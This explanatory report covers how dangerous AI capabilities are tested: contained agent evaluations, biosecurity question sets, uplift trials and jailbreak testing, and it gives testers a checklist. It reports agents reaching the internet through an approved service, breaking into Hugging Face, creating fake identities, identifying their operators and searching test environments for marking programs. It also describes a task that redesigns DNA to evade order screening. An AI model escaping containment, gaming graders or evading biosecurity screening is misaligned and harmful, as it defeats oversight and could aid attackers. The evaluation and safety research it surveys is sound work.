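A model can also learn about its operators without escaping the sandbox. In an April study, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model that can learn this much may also realise that it's being tested.

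### What offline tests miss

An offline test such as Zero Energy can't measure how well a model would find and use things its testers didn't think to include. It also can't include real cloud services or real people to deceive. AISI discovered the fake identities in July because its agents had internet access, and an offline range would probably have missed this behaviour.

Testers can recover some of this evidence by simulating people and websites, as AISI did in its September test, but a model may notice that they aren't real. Another compromise is to allow a few approved downloads, but when OpenAI did this through an internal software service, the agents used the service to reach the internet. It's safer to load the software before the run and then close the connection, though testers may fail to anticipate what the model will need.

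Live monitoring can also make the measured success rate less certain, because a run that testers stop early has no final result. Suppose they run a model 100 times, stop 20 runs for out-of-scope behaviour and see 40 successes in the other 80. If they count the stopped runs as failures, the success rate is 40%. If those runs had continued safely, the rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 60%. Testers should report the stopped runs separately, especially since the model may have been most persistent in those runs.

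Testers can keep monitoring on when they switch off refusals. A monitor that only watches doesn't reduce what the model can do, and it can alert someone to stop a run that has moved beyond its intended target. OpenAI had switched off both refusals and monitoring in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### A checklist for testers

- List every connection out of the test environment, including software installers, shared storage and other internal services. Remove any that the test doesn't need.
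- Try to reach the internet and other internal systems from inside the environment before starting the model. Do this on a supplier's systems too, and assume that at least one barrier will fail.
- Confirm that each task has a solution within the permitted scope. Tell the model that it may stop and report a task as broken.
- Name the permitted targets and forbid all others, including real people. Enforce these limits through the network as well as the instructions.
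- Keep separate runs from sharing files, accounts or messages unless the test is about cooperation.
- Switch off only the safeguards that would interfere with the measurement, and keep monitoring on. Test the monitoring on examples of forbidden behaviour first.
- Store logs where the model can't change them.
- Send requests for permission to a person, or have the automatic reply refuse them.
- Decide who can stop the test, including at night, and how quickly they must act on an alert. After an incident, find out how it happened before restarting.
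- Search all the transcripts for out-of-scope actions, including those from successful runs and older tests. Notify anyone affected.
- Publish the safeguard and network settings with the score, along with the number of runs stopped early and the parts of a real attack that the test left out.

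## Question sets and automated tasks as stand-ins for harm

Testers use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for harmful ones, and infer from the scores how dangerous the model might be. They need proxies because even a well-contained evaluation has to leave out the catastrophe itself. Testers may not release a pathogen to check a model's advice, and a break-in on a cyber range harms no real company.

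Testers have almost no evidence for checking whether a model's test scores predict real harm. A weather forecaster can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed, but testers have no record of how often attackers succeeded using models with different biology scores. Even if attacks became much more likely above a certain score, testers wouldn't know what that score was.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous to publish. A full set of questions about making a weapon, with the right answers, would also serve as a manual. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the developer's first open-weight model, describes an exercise in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The experts who wrote the marking scheme left out several key steps so that it wouldn't help an attacker.

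### Question sets

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that specialists worked out the stages of biological, chemical and cyber attacks and wrote questions about them. The questions test knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team removed anything a specialist flagged as sensitive and took legal advice on US export controls. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

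The team also tested two open-weight models on 122 sensitive biology questions that it had removed and kept private. The models did about as well on these as on the public questions. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable stand-in for more sensitive questions, though that doesn't make them a good stand-in for building a weapon.

Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Their own results show why this caution is needed. Zephyr-7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 65.5% on the biology questions. Guessing accounts for some of that. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

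score = k + (1 − k)/4

so Zephyr knew about 54% of the answers. It would be absurd to conclude that Zephyr was more than halfway to a biological weapon.

Even a low score is reassuring only about what the model remembers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low-skilled person could find much of the material in some categories with ordinary online searches, so a model with web access could find it too.

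The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, tests practical laboratory knowledge, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question presents four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others, so guessing rarely works and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judges each of *n* statements correctly with probability *a*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the question right with probability aⁿ. On questions with seven statements, a model that judges 80% of statements correctly would score about 21%, and one that judges 92% correctly would score about 56%.

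Those are close to the real scores for experts and for the best open-weight model on the text-only questions. The experts may know the field well even though they scored only 21.1%.

SecureBio has since written three more sets. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory work, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, and World-Class Biology (WCB) consists of research problems that require rare expertise and written answers. Reflection AI ran all of these, and the chemistry part of WMDP, on 13 open-weight models in 2026.

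| Question set | Comparison | Best score | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry, 408 questions | 25% by guessing | 78.2% | The model has background knowledge relevant to chemical weapons |
| MBCT, 200 questions | Median expert below 33% | 59.3% | It could help with ordinary laboratory problems |
| VCT, 107 text-only questions | Experts 21.1% | 56.4% | It could give expert-level written advice on virology |
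| HPCT, 100 questions | Median expert below 31% | 61.0% | It could give such advice on pathogens of concern |
| WCB, 96 questions | Average PhD-level biologist below 14% | 47.9% | It could sometimes stand in for a specialist who is hard to find |

The experts who took MBCT and HPCT answered only questions suited to their specialities, while the models answered every question, so the comparison probably favours the experts. Every model still beat the expert score on both tests. The rankings among models are much less reliable, because a score of around 55% on 107 questions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the top three models on VCT were within five points of one another.

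Leading closed models may do better still. SecureBio found that one pre-release checkpoint scored higher on VCT than every model it had previously tested. But refusals make many closed models hard to compare. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in SecureBio's pathogen and molecular biology tests, and did better than the checkpoint on the questions they answered. If a model refuses 90% of a test and gets 60% of the remaining questions right, its raw score is 6%, but it could have scored anywhere from 6% to 96% if it had answered everything.

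### Automated tasks

An automated task requires the model to produce something that a program can check. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. If it submits the right text, it has almost certainly broken in. Exploit benchmarks such as ExploitBench check whether the model's attack on a known flaw works.

In biology, *ABC-Bench* introduces a suite of harmless and dual-use computer-based tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. Reflection AI used two of the dual-use tasks. In fragment design, the agent must divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could buy and rejoin. In screening evasion, it must redesign a sequence so that safety screening for DNA orders misses it but the original can still be recovered.

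| Task | How the test marks an attempt | Best score | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design, 10 DNA sequences | Four automatic checks, all of which the design must pass | 100%, by three models | The model can do one computer-based step of rebuilding a DNA sequence |
| Screening evasion, 10 DNA sequences | Three AI models give marks against a rubric | 46.2% | It might help someone obtain controlled DNA |
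| Irregular's capture-the-flag set, 50 challenges | The model must retrieve the exact flag within 1,000 commands | 31 solved, by two models | It can carry out self-contained attacks on isolated systems |

Reflection AI gives no human scores for these tasks, so it's unclear how many would be difficult for a competent biologist or hacker. The vendor's difficulty ratings are only a rough guide. Most models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy hacking challenges, and none solved more than six of the 14 hard ones, but Reflection AI's model, Beam, solved nine of the easy challenges and the second-highest number of hard ones.

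Beam's 82.1% in fragment design also depends on how timeouts are scored. Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed. Reflection AI excluded two other attempts that ran out of time, and counting those as failures would lower the score to 77%.

Agents can also tailor their work to how they think a test is marked instead of doing the task as intended. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In Reflection AI's biology tasks, Beam and several other models speculated about how the marking worked, and some searched their test environment for the answers or the marking program but found nothing useful. In screening evasion, Beam often assumed that nobody would check whether the original sequence was recoverable, and lost marks when its plan failed. Its 27.9% score therefore partly reflects a wrong guess about the marking, and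 might underestimate what it could do for a user who asked for a working plan.

A good automated task provides stronger evidence than a question set because the model has to use its knowledge. Some cyber tasks, such as attacking fully updated software, directly test the dangerous capability, but no computer-based biology task comes that close to the harm.

### What the tests leave out

An attack takes several steps, and a benchmark may measure only one of them. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of completing that step from 30% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the attacker's overall chance of success triples, but it is still below 1% if another step succeeds only 1% of the time.

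In biology, the missing steps mostly involve physical work. An attacker would need materials, equipment and tacit skill. VCT includes questions about some of this know-how, but a person who knows why cells are dying in a dish may still lack the skill to keep them alive.

Robots may eventually make manual skill less important. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that in June 2025 a model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. A human assistant supplied instructions and photographs and passed on error messages. All three runs worked, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing the DNA, but with so few attempts the true success rate could still be as low as 37%. SecureBio also cautions that its benchmark covers only a small part of what someone would need to acquire and use a dangerous pathogen.

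Question scores may also be a poor guide to harm because they leave out the person using the model. In Reflection AI's planning exercise, 20 people without a science background had five hours to write plans with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Both models score more than twice as high as experts on the text-only VCT questions, yet 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. The sample was tiny and nobody did laboratory work, but the result is a reason not to assume that a novice with an expert-level model becomes an expert.

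In early 2025, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy made a similar criticism of the available tests. It argued that tests should be able to confirm serious risks as well as rule them out, and that most weren't hard or relevant enough to do so. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that government institutes were using, measured skills such as designing protocols and reading tables and figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of its five categories. Open Philanthropy wanted tests built around the hardest necessary steps in an attack, with tasks that would take world-class experts days. Models would have to work out the subtasks and connect them without supervision.

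This criticism applies less to ABC-Bench, because agents must use real software and work through several steps. But in Reflection AI's tests the tasks had time limits of two and a half hours, and scores on the fragment design task no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

Developers also respond by combining many kinds of evidence. Reflection AI acknowledges the limits of each test and says that it interprets the results together, along with refusal tests and the planning exercise. This helps when the tests have different weaknesses, but it doesn't help much with a gap they all share. Reflection AI's biology tests consisted of five question sets and two computer tasks, with no laboratory work, so they can't show whether a novice could grow a virus.

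Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which means no material increase in risk over comparable open-weight models. Beam still had the highest HPCT score of the 13 models, roughly twice the expert score. The rating makes sense as a comparison because four other models scored within a point of Beam, but it is not evidence that Beam's absolute level of knowledge is safe, because the baseline rises with each new open-weight model.

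### Contamination, flawed questions and saturation

A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers in training, a problem called contamination. WMDP has been public since 2024, so developers can train on its questions, deliberately or by accident. To avoid this, SecureBio keeps its newer tests private, according to its *2025 in Review*, and Irregular does the same with its hacking challenges. OpenAI remade ExploitBench with more recent flaws for the same reason.

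Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes in a test. Outsiders can't tell whether the official answer to a private question is wrong, or whether experts score as low as 21% only because the questions are very hard or partly because some official answers are debatable. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 90%, and a model that scores 100% has probably seen the answer key.

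Automated tasks can have faults too. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, so a score of 100% was out of reach. Reflection AI found a smaller fault in its question sets. The instructions used a dollar sign as a placeholder, and some models copied it into their answers, which made the marking software treat correct answers as missing. The company fixed this before scoring.

Reflection AI had a jury of three AI models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, mark the written answers in WCB, but all three were also taking the test. Their marks may have been fair, and majority voting limits the influence of any one model, but a tester could easily avoid the doubt by choosing markers that aren't taking the test.

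Tests also change over time. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports that WMDP has about 3,670 questions, nearly 500 fewer than the 2024 paper reported, so older and newer scores may be based on different questions.

Fragment design is clearly saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten sequences at least once in three attempts. The best scores on the question sets are still below the maximum, but the sets have largely lost their original use. Developers could once cite a model's failure to match experts as reassurance. SecureBio now reports that leading models have passed its expert baselines and are still improving. A further rise from 60% to 80% on HPCT would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much more danger those 20 points would represent.

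### Specialised danger or general ability?

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai showed that scores on the biology tests in a SecureBio dashboard were rising together. One would expect this if the tests mostly measured general ability, since a model that reasons and follows instructions better will usually do better on any exam. If so, developers might learn little from a biology test that they couldn't learn from a cheaper general one.

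Some evidence suggests that the tests also measure something more specific. Li and colleagues trained Zephyr to forget hazardous knowledge, which cut its WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, only slightly above guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method was fairly crude, however, because the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. Reflection AI's results provide similar evidence, since Beam came first on HPCT but scored only 62.4% on WMDP chemistry, near the bottom of the range.

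A tester could separate specialised biology ability from general ability by predicting each model's biology score from its general science score. A score well above the prediction might indicate specialised training. A model that scores about as predicted could still be dangerous, because general reasoning ability also helps attackers.

### BenchRisk

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, a system for scoring benchmarks. It lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, and 196 precautions against them. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. Its risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk that its precautions remove.

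For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark intended for business users, restricts repeated testing, and BenchRisk estimates that this cuts the likelihood to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up these points to give a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility.

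All 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues scored had significant weaknesses on at least one dimension. They scored worst by far on longevity, which measures how well a benchmark stays useful over time. AILuminate scored 75 and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. None of the other 24 scored above 28, mainly because academics usually publish their questions so that others can repeat their work. Sixteen benchmarks also did nothing to address the problem of defining a task too broadly for the questions to cover.

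The scores involve a good deal of judgement. When five of the researchers separately assessed one benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. One of BenchRisk's authors also worked on AILuminate, which ranked highest. Because the assessors relied mostly on public documents, a carefully made benchmark with poor documentation could lose points it deserved.

None of the 26 benchmarks measures hacking ability or knowledge of weapons, but the longevity problem clearly applies to WMDP, whose questions and answers anyone can download. SecureBio's private tests should last longer. McGregor and colleagues accept that keeping tests private hinders science, and don't think every benchmark should become private. The case for privacy is stronger for dangerous-capability tests, because publishing them can spread hazardous knowledge as well as spoil the test. An independent reviewer with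 access to the questions could check them for mistakes without publishing them.

### TakeOverBench and ForesightSafety Bench

Some groups have tried to build a single benchmark for overall catastrophic potential. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* announces a website by two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, that tracks how close AI systems are to being able to take control from people. The site uses only existing scores, which it groups under the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. It links these capabilities to four scenarios in which AI systems take over.

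The groups acknowledge that many benchmarks have no published scores for the newest models, and that RepliBench, one of the tests they track, had gone almost a year without a new run. They also say that researchers don't know what level of each capability would make a takeover possible, and don't always know how to measure it.

TakeOverBench therefore mainly tracks capability. A model could score 100% on one of its component tests well before or well after it became able to do the corresponding part of a takeover. Averaging the nine capabilities would be even more misleading. A model that scored 100% on eight and zero on the ninth would average 89%, but it couldn't carry out a scenario that required all nine.

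One reader objected that careless AI companies might train their models to score highly on the site. The reply was that many dangerous capabilities have little commercial value, and that companies already optimise for the valuable ones and could do so without the site. That seems right for a site that only collects existing scores. The defence would be weaker for someone publishing a new and better test of, for example, self-proliferation.

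For *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote and collected prompts covering 94 kinds of risk, from hate speech and privacy to loss of control, and tested 22 models with and without five jailbreak methods. They mainly report attack success rates, the share of prompts that lead to an unsafe response. Anthropic's Claude models did best overall. Meta's Llama models looked robust when asked directly, but their rate of unsafe responses rose at least several-fold under jailbreaks. Nearly all the models did well on familiar risks such as hateful or illegal content and much worse on newer ones, including risky autonomous behaviour and catastrophic risks.

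Like refusal rates, these rates measure propensity and the strength of safeguards, but not capability. A small, incompetent model with no safety training could score 100% by responding unsafely to every prompt, even if its responses were useless to an attacker. The overall ranking is even less informative about catastrophe, because it combines catastrophic risks with 19 other broad categories, including education and employment.

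Tong and colleagues also found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning was less safe on several measures than the standard version. They take this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety, but one pair of models can't show that the trade-off is general. If it is, a test of capability or propensity alone would underestimate how much more dangerous a new version had become.

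## Trials with people

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Testers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task and ordinary internet access, but let only one group use the model. Graders then score the work without knowing which group produced it. A question set measures a model's knowledge, while a trial also measures whether a particular kind of person can get that knowledge out of the model and use it.

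Each part of the design rules out another explanation for the result. If volunteers could choose their group, the most determined might all choose the model, and the effect of their effort would be mistaken for the effect of the model. Markers who expected the model to help might score its users generously. Without internet access, the comparison group would lack information that any attacker already has, so the trial would no longer measure marginal risk.

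### A framework for measuring uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether people add anything to the model's answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with access to several models scored 25% on SecureBio's molecular biology test, about half the 49% that the best model scored by itself. A more practised user might have come closer to the model's score.

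The framework's main measure is a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A U of 1 means no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety, but no single threshold suits every task. If 55% of the internet group succeed, U can't exceed 1.8, because success rates stop at 100%. If 1% succeed, 95% of people would still fail after a fivefold uplift. Testers should therefore publish both success rates along with the ratio.

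If at least one participant succeeds with the model and none succeed without it, U is infinite. Under the framework, this is a warning that deserves the highest scrutiny, but it can easily happen by chance in a small trial. If 2% of people could do the task unaided, a comparison group of 30 would have no successes about 55% of the time.

Missing a real danger is worse in these trials than raising a false alarm, which is the error most research tries to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test. For this test, researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be tolerable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

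One proposal is to check proxy tasks by testing whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on the task of concern. For the most dangerous tasks, researchers could check the prediction only on other safe tasks and hope that it also holds for the dangerous ones.

### Design choices that change the result

| Choice | How it can shift the measured uplift |
|---|---|
| Participants' skill | Beginners have more to gain but may not notice bad advice. Experts can judge the advice but may not need it for routine work |
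| Training in using the model | Too little training understates what a practised attacker could get from the model |
| Safeguards | Refusals lower the uplift, so the result reflects the safeguards as well as the model's ability |
| Length | A short trial may end before people learn to use the model well. A long one also gives the internet group time to catch up |
| Materials supplied | Giving everyone the key document or equipment removes obstacles that the model might have helped with |
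| Outcome | Partial progress is easier to detect than a finished product, but it is further from the harm |

The materials given to participants made a clear difference in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Novices with models did better than the internet group on seven of eight sets of computer-based tasks. The exception was a long virology task, on which they scored 53% and the internet group 58%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, so participants had much less to look up with a model. An accidental omission from the participants' instructions also makes that result less reliable.

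### The wet-laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices do physical laboratory work. Active Site, an American non-profit, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

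Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

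An independent statistician assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in. The developers' safety classifiers were off, but the models could still have refused requests because of their training. Network controls blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

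The participants knew whether they had a model, but the people who assessed their samples didn't. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and shuffled those from both groups together. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended but before learning who was in which group, so it couldn't have picked a mark to favour either one.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
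|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial's preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, and the models made no significant difference to it. The cell culture result falls just short of statistical significance. Counting only the people who attended at least 35 sessions makes it significant, but that comparison is weaker because people's reasons for dropping out may have differed between the groups.

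The less demanding measures mostly favour the models. Participants who used them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than the primary outcome.

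### What nine completions can rule out

The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. A group of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than the team, experts or forecasters expected. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so one more or one fewer success in either arm of the trial would have noticeably changed the ratio between the two success rates.

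The 95% interval for the primary outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6%, the interval is consistent with models raising it to about 17%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial can rule out much larger effects. A fivefold uplift would have meant about 25 completions in the model group instead of four, and the trial would almost certainly have detected it. The result is therefore reassuring evidence about mid-2025 models under the framework's example limit of 5, but the trial fails the equivalence test if the limit is 2. Detecting a doubling with 95% reliability would take roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as took part.

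The risk of an outbreak need not rise in proportion to laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, this would be associated with twice the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

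A modest uplift on each task can still produce a large overall uplift. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of someone with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps, and argues that help with a few of them would leave the overall odds extremely low. If a model raised the chance at three steps from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to about 2%. If it did the same for all seven, the overall chance would be about 8%, a tenfold increase. The number of steps a model helps with therefore matters as much as how much it helps at any one step, and the trial covered only part of the process.

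### Converting 4.7 times the odds

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, seems to show a much larger effect. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used leading models as for people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference this large.

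Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives 0.52, which is a probability of 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or about 34%. In general, if *p* is the success rate without the model and *R* is the odds ratio, the success rate with the model is

Rp ÷ (1 − p + Rp)

AISI doesn't give the internet group's success rate beside the odds ratio, and the practical meaning of 4.7 depends heavily on it.

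| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with the model | Range implied by the confidence interval | Ratio of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3–7% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24–47% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 55–77% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models make success "almost five times more likely". That figure is an odds ratio, so the claim is roughly true only if hardly anyone succeeds without a model. Zhang and colleagues make the same mistake in their own summary, where they describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is also an odds ratio, and accuracy actually rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

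AISI's 4.7 also can't be compared directly with the laboratory trial's 1.4, because the 4.7 is an odds ratio and the 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. If half of AISI's internet group wrote feasible protocols, the 4.7 would correspond to a 1.6-fold increase in the success rate, well within the laboratory trial's interval. If only 10% did, the gap between the two results would be real and large.

### Why written plans and completed work give different answers

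Even if both were measured in the same units, one would expect more uplift on written tasks than in lab work. A model can write most of a protocol for a participant to hand in, but it can't do the pipetting. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to transfer a liquid properly, and that biologists learn such skills mainly by watching someone and then failing repeatedly. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

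Written tests are also easier to pass than laboratory work because of how testers mark them. AISI scores protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below five means that an essential component is missing. But a protocol can include every essential component and still contain an error that ruins the experiment. AISI checked its scoring by trying selected protocols in a laboratory, but that doesn't show that the novices who wrote protocols could have carried them out.

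Such errors seem to have been common. Models frequently gave the Active Site participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants using models requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, they also found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only obstacle.

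Models that give better advice could produce a much larger uplift with the same novices if bad advice was the main obstacle in the trial, but they might change little if the main obstacle was poor manual skill. The participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Models have since improved considerably on biology tests, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model released in late 2026.

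*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The evidence tends to support this, but the studies the review compares also differ in their participants, length and tasks. A better-controlled test would have the same people write a protocol and then carry it out.

### Developers' trials and later models

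Most developers' trials stop at the plan. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, mostly by developers, and many are small or poorly documented.

| Organisation | Task | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons | Not published | 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one trial; in another, 1.5 for the same model and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 |
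| Anthropic | Reconstruct a virus | Not published | 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4, 1.97 for Opus 4.5 |
| OpenAI | Research questions on creating a biological threat | 100, with 25 per condition | 1.15, not significant |
| RAND | Plan a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94, not significant |
| Meta | Complete a cybersecurity challenge | 62 staff volunteers | No figure published, not significant |

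Anthropic's virus figures rise with each newer model. The trend may well be real, but without the sample sizes nobody can tell how much of it is noise. In two trials of weapons planning, Sonnet 3.7 had ratios of 2.1, which was statistically significant, and 1.5, which wasn't. These ratios compare scores, so 2.1 doesn't mean that people were twice as likely to succeed.

AISI mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no results for a comparison group. The heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more persistent. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

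Few trials have tested 2026 models. Reflection AI's planning exercise with Beam used one, but it had no internet-only group, so it can't show how much the model adds. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of a 2026 model.

### Cost, speed, ethics and realism

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model to a trial would be fairly cheap. Staff time was a bigger obstacle, because the trial needed four people for more than a year.

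A more serious objection is that trials are slow. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression fitted to earlier trials. Nine evaluations with different tasks and scoring are far too few to fit such a regression reliably, though the approach could eventually save a lot of work.

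Twice-yearly trials suit models that developers can still restrict after release. If a trial found a large uplift from a model that the developer hosts, the developer could tighten its safeguards. It couldn't do that for an open-weight model after release, so the trial would have to happen before then.

A realistic trial raises an ethical problem because it may teach participants dangerous skills. Active Site addressed much of this problem by using harmless materials, getting approval from an ethics board, and having biosecurity and national security experts authorise publication. But precautions also make a trial less like an attack. Participants never had to combine their separate results into one project, and the team simplified some of the tasks.

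Participants also differ from attackers in ways that could make a trial understate or overstate the risk. Active Site's volunteers were paid by the hour, couldn't study the tasks at home and stopped after eight weeks. A determined attacker could work for a year, learn to use the models properly and pay for help. About 40% of the volunteers with models never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong, though a more experienced user probably would have. But the volunteers started with a working laboratory and a list of available supplies, which many attackers would never obtain.

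The average uplift might also be slight even though the number of capable attackers had grown, if models mainly help a small number of gifted or persistent people. Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core tasks without any AI, so a few novices could already do them under these conditions. A trial would need many more participants to detect whether models increase that small number.

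Trials with novices have little bearing on thresholds for expert users, such as Anthropic's CB-2, which is about well-resourced teams making new weapons. METR's author expects trials with experts to be substantially harder because specialists are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define, but wants researchers to start piloting them now.

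## Testing the model with its safeguards on

Tests with safeguards on measure how much of a model's ability its users can access. OpenAI had Astra write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a software flaw. The model completed 2.4% of the tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. It was equally capable both times, so the gap is a fairly direct measure of the safeguards' effect.

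Those tasks show how the model responds to someone who asks openly. An attacker who gets a refusal may reword the request and try again, so testers also do red-teaming, in which they play the attacker and try to get harmful answers past the safeguards.

### Four layers of safeguards

A company that hosts its own model can put several layers of safeguards between an attacker and a harmful answer, starting with the model's trained refusals. To test the refusals alone, testers send requests to the model with the other layers switched off. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra worked this way, so they cover only the refusals.

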